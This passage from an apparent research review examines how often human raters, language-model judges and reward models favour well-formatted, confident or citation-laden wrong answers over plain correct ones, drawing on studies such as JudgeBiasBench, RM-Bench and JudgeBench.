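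The usual safeguards detect inattentive raters, but not raters who are unwilling to check the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), another public voting site, counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed its checks. Voters also passed 100 of 102 tests in which one answer was off topic. But a voter can read both answers attentively and still not know which one is true.

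Other results fit the effort explanation less well. If raters missed errors mainly because they had to search for evidence, they should do well when the evidence is in front of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labeled as factually consistent and, with a language model suggesting possible errors, found inconsistencies in 128 of them. Comparing a summary with its source still takes work, so this result is weaker evidence against the effort explanation than against the idea that raters miss errors only because they lack access to the evidence.

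*Bias in the Loop* (2025) directly varied the effort needed to reject a label. Its participants reviewed labels that an AI system had filled in on tables of emissions data. When they had to supply a correction for every label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and let more errors through, as expected under the effort explanation. But they also made fewer needless corrections, and their overall accuracy rose slightly, from 66% to 68%. Bonuses for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

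Raters may also believe the false claim. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people choose the answer that feels right given what they already think, so their ratings reflect widespread misconceptions. A rater who already believes a claim has no reason to check it, however easy that would be. In a small hand check of conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, a judgment that extra time or pay would probably not have changed.

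### Search tools and practice

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the best recent measurement of crowd raters against checked answers. In the study, 475 crowd raters judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. They could research online and rated only accuracy, so good writing could help a sentence's rating only by making it seem more accurate. Individual verdicts matched labels from more careful human raters 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict on each sentence matched 80.6% of the time, and a language model trained to check facts with a search engine matched 87.7%. The labels themselves may contain mistakes. The scoring counts missed errors, false alarms and "can't confidently assess" responses all as wrong.

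Access to search therefore did not bring the crowd close to full accuracy. In a later round, raters from the same pool reached 82.7% without help, which Jain and colleagues attribute to practice. More careful work could also explain the gain, since the raters completed about 13 sentences an hour, averaged over versions of the task with and without AI help, compared with 25 in the first round.

Jain and colleagues also tested ways to make checking easier, using the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least sure. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's search results and quotations from web pages raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because raters then followed the AI when it was wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already found that 80 crowd raters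 relied too heavily on a model's explanations when those were wrong. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' work, the quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

Even when people use search tools, they may not check the right thing. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while getting information from a chatbot, but many still relied on the chatbot too much. Some asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer.

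### Expert raters

Specialists should be able to check answers more easily, because they can recognise some false claims without looking them up. Non-specialists can be badly misled. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated inaccurate AI answers to medical questions about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Accuracy still had some effect on their ratings, since only the accurate AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on most measures.

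*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 20,000 votes from researchers on answers to scientific questions. In the first phase, every voter had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. Voters favoured answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and disfavoured answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154), whereas public voters on Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Expertise may well explain the difference, but the two sites also differ in other ways. SciArena's questions were all scientific, its answers drew on retrieved research papers, and Zhao and colleagues removed Markdown formatting before anyone voted.

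Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community and felt able to judge 133 of them. They considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. They checked whether other people would agree with each vote, which is a weaker test than checking each answer's claims.

Experts also limit the effort they put into checking answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists tested a system that answers questions from scholarly literature, and only one set out to check whether its citations were correct. The others who found wrong citations came across them by chance. The study attributes this to the experts not knowing that models often invent citations, and to the burden of checking them in a session with limited time. *OmniScientist* (2025) found that voters on another platform for scientific answers tended to favour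 answers with more citations, even when those answers discussed each work only briefly.

These studies suggest that expertise and search tools narrow the gap but don't close it. Expert raters are still more likely to reward accuracy when they know the subject and have time to check, and a job title or degree doesn't guarantee either.

### Agreement with the crowd as a test of a judge

These findings limit what a developer can learn by comparing a language model judge with crowd votes. Suppose a crowd picks the correct answer in a share c of comparisons between one true and one false answer, and a judge agrees with the crowd in a share a of them. The judge is right when it agrees with a correct crowd verdict or disagrees with a wrong one. Without ties, its accuracy can therefore lie anywhere from

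|a + c − 1| to 1 − |a − c|.

Jain and colleagues' unaided raters judged single sentences correctly roughly 75% of the time. If a crowd is right 75% of the time and a judge agrees with it 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy could be anything from 55% to 95%. A developer who selected judges by agreement would choose one that copied every crowd verdict, and so was right 75% of the time, over one that was always right, because the second would agree with the crowd only 75% of the time.

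Even when human raters largely agree, they may all have missed the same error, and collecting more votes does not solve this problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from a French site, notes that rankings built from such votes measure preference and not, directly, factual accuracy. Feuer and colleagues found that language model judges' preferences correlate closely with human preferences but only weakly with results on tests that have fixed answers.

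An experimenter testing whether a judge picks the correct answer needs labels that don't depend on anyone's preference. Tan and colleagues took difficult exam, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions with known answers or automatic tests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions that it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each. Many strong judges of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing on the 350 pairs. The pairs were probably hardest for GPT-4o, because they came from questions it could not answer reliably.

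This method works only for questions whose answers someone can verify. Because one model wrote both answers in a similar style, the method tests whether a judge can find the error, but not whether the judge would overlook it if the wrong answer were better written.

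## How often does a polished wrong answer beat a plain correct one?

In the most direct recent test, three language model judges failed to choose a plain correct answer over a well-formatted wrong one in 2% to 9% of trials. The failure rate was 1% to 8% when the wrong answer was confidently worded, and 21% to 49% when it cited invented research. The questions were probably easy for these judges, so the rates may be higher on hard ones. Judges show far stronger preferences in experiments that change only the formatting, but there they have no factual reason to choose either answer.

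### Same content, different formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured the effect of formatting alone in experiments run between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten each in mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and creative writing. Each answer had a Markdown version and a plain prose version with the same content. Five judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict.

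Soumik gave each judge a signed bias score:

b = P(prefers Markdown) − P(prefers plain prose)

The score b runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no overall preference. If a judge declares a tie with probability t, it picks the Markdown version with probability (1 + b − t)/2. A judge that never declares a tie and scores +0.76 therefore picks the Markdown version 88% of the time.

| Judge | All questions | Mathematics | Factual questions | Creative writing |
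|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

Each topic's score rests on only ten questions, so small differences mean little. GPT-4o looks neutral overall partly because it favoured Markdown for mathematics and facts but prose for creative writing, and these preferences cancel out. The two Gemini models and Claude almost always chose Markdown for mathematics and factual questions, where correctness usually matters most. The order of the answers had almost no effect on any judge. Length had a smaller effect than formatting on every judge except Llama, whose preference for longer answers scored +0.44.

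A preference for Markdown could be reasonable if headings and lists make technical answers easier to read. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs and preferred Markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked Markdown 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so they had no strong shared preference. The 95% confidence interval around their 57% runs from about 44% to 69%, so a judge at 97% clearly differs from these two readers, but one at 73% may not differ by much.

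These scores measure the effect of formatting, not fluency. Both versions were in ordinary English, so the experiment can't show how the judges would react to bad grammar. It also can't show whether formatting outweighs a factual error, because a judge that compared the facts first and used formatting only to break ties would score +1.00 without choosing any answer it had identified as wrong.

### Formatted wrong answers against plain correct ones

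In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues tested whether style outweighs correctness. They had a language model rewrite pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, to make the wrong answer more impressive and the correct one less so.

Yin and colleagues made 500 pairs of answers, one wrong and one correct, for each of three tests. The formatting test used school mathematics problems. The wrong solution had typeset equations, step headings and labels, while the correct one was plain text. The other two tests used TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In one, the wrong answer used phrases such as "It is definitively established that", and the correct one used hedges such as "It is possible that". In the other, the wrong answer cited invented research and the correct one cited nothing. The researchers read 50 examples from each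 test and confirmed that the rewriting had kept the original factual content.

This table shows how often each judge failed to pick the correct answer under an ordinary prompt:

| Judge | Wrong answer well formatted | Wrong answer confident | Wrong answer with invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 21.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 7.6% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8.8% | 7.2% | 49.0% |

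The main results don't include scores for the same pairs before rewriting, so some of these failures may have nothing to do with style. The test of confident wording provides a rough baseline for the citation test, because both took their questions from the same source. Gemma 4 picked the correct answer 93% of the time in the confident wording test, even though the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. It could evidently tell most of the true answers from the false ones, but it did no better than chance when the false ones had citations.

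A citation such as "according to a 2025 study" is a claim about evidence as well as a matter of style. A judge without a search engine can't check whether the study exists, and can reasonably give the citation some weight. But these judges gave citations enough weight to accept many answers they would probably have rejected otherwise.

Yin and colleagues also ran two existing tests on the same judges. When the wrong answer to a science question had a more positive tone, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b each failed about 14% of the time and Gemma 4 failed 21% of the time. When the wrong solution to a mathematics problem was longer, they failed 6%, 5% and 24% of the time, respectively.

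The low failure rates for formatting are compatible with the strong preferences that Soumik found. Suppose a judge never chooses an answer that it has identified as wrong, but misses the error in a share m of pairs and then chooses by formatting alone. If it never declares a tie, it picks the formatted wrong answer with probability

m × (1 + b)/2.

With b at +0.76, a judge that misses 3% of errors picks the wrong answer in 2.6% of trials. A judge that misses 40% picks it in 35% of trials, compared with 20% if it had no preference for formatting. The same preference causes few extra mistakes on easy questions and many on hard ones. School mathematics is easy for current models, and TruthfulQA has been public for years, so some judges may have seen its answers in training.

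### Verdicts that change with the style

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, compared each judge's verdicts before and after a change of style. Their test set, JudgeBiasBench (March 2026), starts from pairs of answers in which human annotators had marked one as better. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both, removing a feature such as rich formatting from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. The main measure is a flip rate:

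flip rate = (pairs judged correctly before but not after) / (pairs judged correctly before)

JudgeBiasBench covers twelve kinds of bias, including style, position, and mentions of race or gender. The table shows the flip rates for formatting and assertive wording, and its last two columns give the accuracy over all twelve kinds. The accuracy after the changes is calculated from the number of verdicts that flipped in each direction.

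| Judge | Flips, formatting | Flips, assertive wording | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1% | 35.3% | 69.1% | 47.6% |
| Prometheus 7B | 53.2% | 68.4% | 66.1% | 46.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 5.9% | 83.9% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 11.6% | 83.4% | 78.5% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 10.3% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.2% | 9.0% | 80.4% | 78.2% |

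Prometheus is a small model trained specifically to judge. It and the study's three other specialised judges had higher flip rates than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 for both formatting and assertive wording.

The flip rate overstates the net harm to the stronger judges. Across all twelve kinds of bias, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, although 10.2% of its correct verdicts flipped. Some of its verdicts may have been so close that almost any change to the pair would have reversed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 the other way, so the added features clearly pulled it toward the worse answers.

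Zhou and colleagues' filtering of the pairs probably pushes the rates in the opposite direction. After the rewriting, they kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer the annotators marked as better, which left 304 of the 500 formatting pairs. Some of the rejected pairs were presumably faulty because the rewriting had changed their content. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for Markdown of the five judges Soumik tested, so the filter may also have removed pairs in which the formatting changed its choice. Those are the pairs most likely to sway other judges.

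The labels also record which answer people preferred, not which was factually correct. An annotator may have preferred an answer partly for its layout, so a judge that changes its verdict when the layout moves to the other answer has not necessarily missed an error. These results are therefore weaker evidence about correctness than those of Yin and colleagues, who started with answers known to be right or wrong.

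### Reward models

RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, tests reward models in a similar way, using easy, normal and hard pairs of answers. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer has the richer style, so a model's error rate on them measures how often it prefers a polished wrong answer to a plainer correct one.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* the RM-Bench scores of 17 reward models they trained, including three poor ones for comparison. The other 14 scored between 65.9% and 71.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Each scored 10 to 21 points higher on the original RewardBench, which uses the same pool of questions without the variation in style. The wrong answers in RM-Bench also contain subtler errors, so style may explain only part of this gap.

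These overall scores could hide a serious weakness on the hard pairs. Each level of difficulty contains three of the nine pairings, so the overall score is the average of the three levels. A score of 70% could mean 70% at every level, or 90% on easy pairs, 75% on normal ones and 45% on hard ones. In the second case, the polished wrong answer would beat the plainer correct one in more than half of the hard pairs.

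JudgeBiasBench isolates formatting better. Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models, and moving the formatting to the worse answer flipped 20% to 50% of their correct verdicts. The two best models were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers used an unusually large and carefully filtered set of preferences. Before the changes, one of these, built on Llama 3.1 8B, was 83.0% accurate, and a reward model that Malik and colleagues built on a version of the same Llama model was 83.1% accurate. Moving the formatting flipped 20.4% of the Skywork model's correct verdicts and 35.2% of the other model's.

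### Research ideas

Few readers can quickly check whether a research proposal is sound, so proposals are a harder test than school mathematics. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues built SciStyleBench (August 2026) from 600 ideas in papers presented at two machine learning conferences. Each idea has 15 versions, including the original text and rewrites by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Some rewrites change only the style, for example by making the text longer, more visionary or more certain. Others change the substance by removing supporting detail or adding a logical weakness or useful information. Mixed versions change both, for example by describing a flawed method with great confidence.

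A judge scores each version separately for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity, first without any literature, then with a fixed set of abstracts from the field, and then with abstracts retrieved for that idea. Ji and colleagues calculate three measures from the scores.

The style bias index measures how far scores move when only the style changes. Its formula subtracts the score of a plain version from the scores of the styled version and of a neutral paraphrase, and then compares the two results. The plain version's score cancels out, which leaves

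style bias index = average of |score(styled version) − score(paraphrase)|.

The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score. The adversarial win rate is the same share for pairs in which the better idea is plain and the worse one has persuasive packaging. A good judge has a low index and two high rates. These are the averages over the three literature conditions:

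| Judge | Style bias index | Substance recognition | Adversarial wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.617 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 | 0.457 | 0.567 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.979 | 0.143 | 0.117 |
| Average | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |

A substance recognition rate of 0.504 does not necessarily mean that a judge is guessing, because the better version has to score strictly higher and equal scores count as failures. Suppose a judge ranks 50% of the pairs correctly, gives equal scores in 40% and ranks 10% wrongly. Its rate is 0.5, although it favours the better version five times as often as the worse one. The extreme case is OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers. On the fixed set of abstracts, both of its rates were 0 and its style bias index was only 0.078, which suggests that it gave nearly every version the same scores.

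Equal scores explain less of Llama's result, because Llama's scores moved by about a point on average when only the style changed. Without any literature, its adversarial win rate was 0.01, so it probably gave many of the packaged weak ideas higher scores than the sound ones. Excluding Llama would raise the average substance recognition rate to 0.62 and the average adversarial win rate to 0.70.

For three of the four judges, the adversarial win rate was higher than the substance recognition rate. It should have been lower if persuasive style regularly hid weak substance. The comparison is rough because the two rates use different pairs, and the adversarial pairs may differ more in substance. Some judges may also have marked down the exaggerated language. Still, the title *Style Wins, Substance Loses* describes Llama's results better than those of the other three judges.

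The style bias index ignores the direction of a change, so it can't show whether the restyling raised or lowered a score. It also counts random variation in scoring. Clarity scores changed the most, by an average of 1.185 points, but clarity depends partly on how an idea is written. Human annotators found that the restyling had preserved the scientific substance in about 93% of the pairs they checked, so a few of the score changes may be justified by differences in substance.

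Even so, a research team that used such a judge to choose which ideas to pursue would sometimes pick different ones because of the wording. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyled them and ranked them again, about 5% of the top five and about 16% of the top 30 changed.

### Do stronger judges do better?

Stronger judges usually make fewer mistakes when style and correctness conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate in all three new tests by Yin and colleagues. In JudgeBiasBench, formatting changes flipped 41% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, but only 12% to 22% of the correct verdicts from stronger general-purpose models.

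But the pattern isn't consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of any judge in JudgeBiasBench before the changes, yet formatting flipped 22.1% of its correct verdicts. The rate was similar, at 22.4%, for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with an accuracy of 75.8%. In SciStyleBench, Qwen3.5-4B beat the larger Qwen3.5-27B on both rates, by more than chance would explain. The printed uncertainties match the variance of a rate based on 100 comparisons, which implies a standard error of at most 0.05 for each rate in a single condition. Ties may explain the wide gap, since the larger model's scores moved less when the style changed and it may have tied more often.

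When content is equal, stronger models don't appear to prefer formatting any less. Of the models Soumik tested, GPT-4o, one of the older ones, had the weakest preference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest. A better judge probably detects more errors, so formatting determines fewer of its verdicts, but it can still determine the verdict when the judge detects no error.

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to models that reason at length before they answer. Their results only partly support this. Kimi K2, which they don't count as a reasoning model, had an overall flip rate of 12.4%, close to those of the reasoning models o4-mini (12.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 (11.8%).

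None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so their rates may not hold for the newest judges.

### Injected and natural errors

Many of these experiments, like Wu and Aji's, use errors that a language model inserted on request. If these errors are easier to notice than the ones models make by themselves, the experiments overstate how well judges do in ordinary use.

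The factuality part of RewardBench 2 has 475 questions from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so a judge that guesses is right 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers contain natural errors. For the others, Malik and colleagues instructed a model to make subtle factual mistakes. They tried versions with only natural errors, only induced errors and a mixture, and the version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models.

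A later sentence in the same passage reports "no clear difference in difficulty", which seems to contradict this. But it most likely refers to whether all four answers to a question came from one model or from several, which Malik and colleagues also tested. On this reading, natural errors are harder to detect than induced ones, and mixing answers from different models makes little difference. The paper doesn't give the size of the gap between natural and induced errors.

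One sample answer suggests why induced errors may be easier to detect. Asked how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, a model wrote that a "bat-smacking bonus" applies to sixes in Test matches. No such rule exists, and the odd phrase alone might alert a judge that knows little about cricket. Natural mistakes are more likely to resemble things people say about the subject.

The best judge on Malik and colleagues' final mixture, a language model trained for evaluation, picked the accurate answer 87.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4%. Larger models did not always score higher here either, since a Skywork reward model with only 8 billion parameters scored 84.6%.

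Choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the results for pairs. When Claude Opus 4 fails, one to three of the three inaccurate answers have beaten the accurate one, so its average accuracy on the underlying pairs would be between about 83% and 94%. The answers also have uncontrolled differences in style, so a failure may or may not be due to style.

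The labels also depend on language models. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers to each question, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of questions on which the two models disagreed. An answer labeled as accurate could therefore still contain an error that both models missed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labeled answer on every remaining question when asked about accuracy. When Malik and colleagues later tested the same model as a general judge of quality, it scored only 73.3%. The comparison was unplanned, and equal ratings or random variation between runs may explain some of the difference. But the model may also have given less weight to accuracy when the question was about quality in general.

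## Do judges miss factual errors, or see them and discount them?

Judges do both. On questions they find hard, they often fail to detect the error. On easier ones, they may be able to tell which answer is more accurate and still prefer the other, as GPT-4 did in Wu and Aji's experiment when the instructions combined several criteria. The two failures can produce the same verdict, but they need different remedies. The best-known experiment on the subject, by Feuer and colleagues, can't show which failure occurred.

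If a judge detects a certain kind of error with probability p and deducts w points when it does, its average deduction for that error is p × w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge deducts 1.0 point for a factual error but detects only 60% of them, and deducts 0.7 points for a grammatical error and detects every one. Its average deduction is 0.6 points for a factual error and 0.7 for a grammatical one, so it gives higher average grades to answers with a factual error than to answers with a grammatical error, even though it deducts more for a factual error when it detects one.

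A second judge could produce the same averages by noticing every factual error and deducting only 0.6 points for it. Comparing answers in pairs separates the two judges. Let each one choose between a false answer in good English and a true answer with a grammatical error. The first judge picks the false answer only when it misses the error, in 40% of trials, while the second picks it every time. Doubling the deduction for factual errors cures the second judge but doesn't help the first:

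| Judge | Factual errors noticed | Deduction when noticed | Average deduction | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| First, deduction doubled | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Second | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% |
| Second, deduction doubled | 100% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0% |

A new instruction can change both how many errors real judges notice and how much weight they give them. Judges told to consider only accuracy give it full weight, but they may also read more carefully and notice more errors.

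### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer and colleagues published their experiment in 2024 and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, so the judge models it used are now old. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. A model's score is its win rate. They rewrote the judge's instructions so that it first rated the answers on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. The instructions didn't rank the criteria.

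They then measured how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. These are the average correlations for four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges silently reweight the criteria in favour of style and completeness. For several reasons, the table may not show this.

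The judge gives the style score itself, in the same reply as the verdict. A judge that favors an answer overall may score it highly on everything, which would produce the same correlation as if style had decided the verdict. Questions in one prompt can also affect each other. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a judge rated the quality of explanations more accurately just after answering a more specific question about them than when asked about quality alone.

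Correctness also correlates highly with the overall score, and with style. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on GPT-4o's individual ratings. This method looks for a few underlying variables that could explain a set of correlations. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on the same variable. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between GPT-4o's ratings for correctness and style. When two scores are this closely correlated, a gap between 0.999 and 0.881 is weak evidence of how much weight each one had.

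The instructions caused some of the overlap because they defined a correct answer as one that was factually right, free of typos and compliant with any request about style or formatting. The correlations also use average scores for only a few models, and judges could agree on how to rank the models while weighing the criteria quite differently on individual answers.

### One wrong fact against a new tone

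A second experiment by Feuer and colleagues is better evidence, because it changed the answers. They took the answers of their top-scoring model and altered every one in a particular way. GPT-4o mini then judged them again. The table shows how far the score fell, and what would become of a score of 40:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score | A score of 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% | 37 |
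| One salient fact made wrong | 13% | 35 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% | 15 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 2 |

The sarcastic version changes far more of the answer than the false version does. In the published example, a user asks for help building a chatbot that answers questions from data files, and the original reply is several hundred words long. To make it false, the researchers reversed one piece of advice, so that it recommended leaving the extracted data inconsistently formatted. The sarcastic version changes the tone of nearly every section, with remarks such as "Because reading is overrated." A fairer test would have compared one sarcastic sentence with one false sentence, or a sarcastic answer with one that was false throughout.

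Shortening the chatbot answer also removed its explanations of what each tool for reading PDF files is for, so a judge could reasonably have marked the short version down as less complete. The sarcastic version violated the judge's criteria, which explicitly asked for a conversational and friendly tone.

Even if the changes had been equally large, the 13% would depend both on how often the judge detected errors and on how much weight it gave them. GPT-4o mini may have missed most of the altered facts, or detected them and given them little weight. Feuer and colleagues don't report whether it could identify the altered fact when asked. An error also changes a pairwise verdict only if the penalty for it is larger than the answer's lead over the other answer.

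Another test in the same paper suggests that a judge is more likely to penalize a flaw that is easy to see. The researchers added real references to another model's answers, expecting the judge to reward the appearance of authority. Instead, the score fell by 48% to 49%, and GPT-4o mini often complained that the citations were unnecessary, a flaw it could spot without knowing the subject. Yin and colleagues later found that invented research helped wrong answers win, but their citations supported the specific claim in dispute, whereas many of the references in the earlier test had little to do with the answer.

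### Judge scores and tests with known answers

If judges gave correctness enough weight, the models they rate highly should also do well on tests with fixed answers. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM check answers against known solutions, Arena-Hard uses a language model judge, and Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public.

| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
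|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The judge's ranking is closer to the public's than to the ranking from either test with known answers, but with only eight models the correlations are very uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval is about −0.30 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.51, and about 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81.

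For a larger test, the researchers combined 19 existing test sets into SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"), which has 152,380 items covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to follow three models through preference tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The judge's scores for the three models rose from 4.3 to 12.4, from 18.0 to 40.8 and from 9.2 to 13.8, while all three lost 1.0 to 1.8 points in world knowledge.

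A judge's score can therefore more than double while a model's knowledge slightly declines. Preference tuning may have made the answers more complete or better organised, and Arena-Hard asks different questions from a knowledge test, so this can happen without the judge overlooking or excusing any error. The choice of questions may matter little, though, since replacing the Arena-Hard questions with ones from non-technical internet forums barely changed the ranking of models.

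### What judges notice and what they prioritize

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two stages more directly. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked for an overall choice. In separate prompts, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail or factual accuracy. Asking separately reduces the risk that one rating will influence another.

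Judges that picked different winners usually still agreed about the answers' qualities but differed in how much weight they gave each quality. Excluding two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the answers, pairs of judges that picked different winners gave the same verdict on a quality in 85.9% of comparisons. For example, the remaining 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better, although all 19 found the same plan more specific.

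Correctness was an exception. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of comparisons, and on which had the correct final answer in 66.0%. If one answer really is more accurate, at least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree about accuracy. Since they disagreed in 35.8% of these comparisons, their average error rate across all of them is at least 17.9%.

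These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary pairs. If judges give accuracy a lot of weight, the pairs on which they choose different winners will tend to be those where they disagree about accuracy. The wording of the quality also mattered, since agreement on which answer had more "hallucinations" (invented claims) was 89.2%. Still, the results suggest that judges have more trouble recognising correctness than most other qualities.

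Judges also differed in their priorities. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave each quality by predicting its overall choices from its ratings of the separate qualities. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights summarise a judge's choices but don't show how it reached them. A stricter comparison was limited to cases where two judges had both given consistent verdicts on at least 20 qualities and agreed on all of them. They still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases.

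### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge without a reference answer should do badly on questions it can't answer itself. JudgeBench (Tan et al.), which pairs a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, offers some evidence for this.

The scores need careful reading. Each judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie. A judge that flips a coin each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score 0%. If a judge recognises the correct answer in a share k of pairs and guesses on the rest with a success rate of g, its score is

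s = k + (1 − k) × g.

GPT-4o scored 56.6%. If it guessed at random each time, it recognised the correct answer in about 42% of pairs. If its guesses followed some irrelevant feature of the text, and so stayed the same in both orders, half of them would count as correct, and the share it recognised would be only about 13%. If it always guessed the first answer, that share would be 57%. GPT-4o was therefore not necessarily close to guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe it that way.

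They also had four models answer the questions themselves. The table gives the percentage that each model solved, followed by its score as a judge:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
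| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

Overall, the models that solved more questions were also better judges. But these are averages for four models, and they don't show whether a judge misjudges the same questions it fails to solve. The coding results show that being able to solve a problem doesn't ensure that a model judges answers to it correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the pairs of answers correctly. Zheng and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that GPT-4 misjudged answers to a mathematics problem it could solve on its own.

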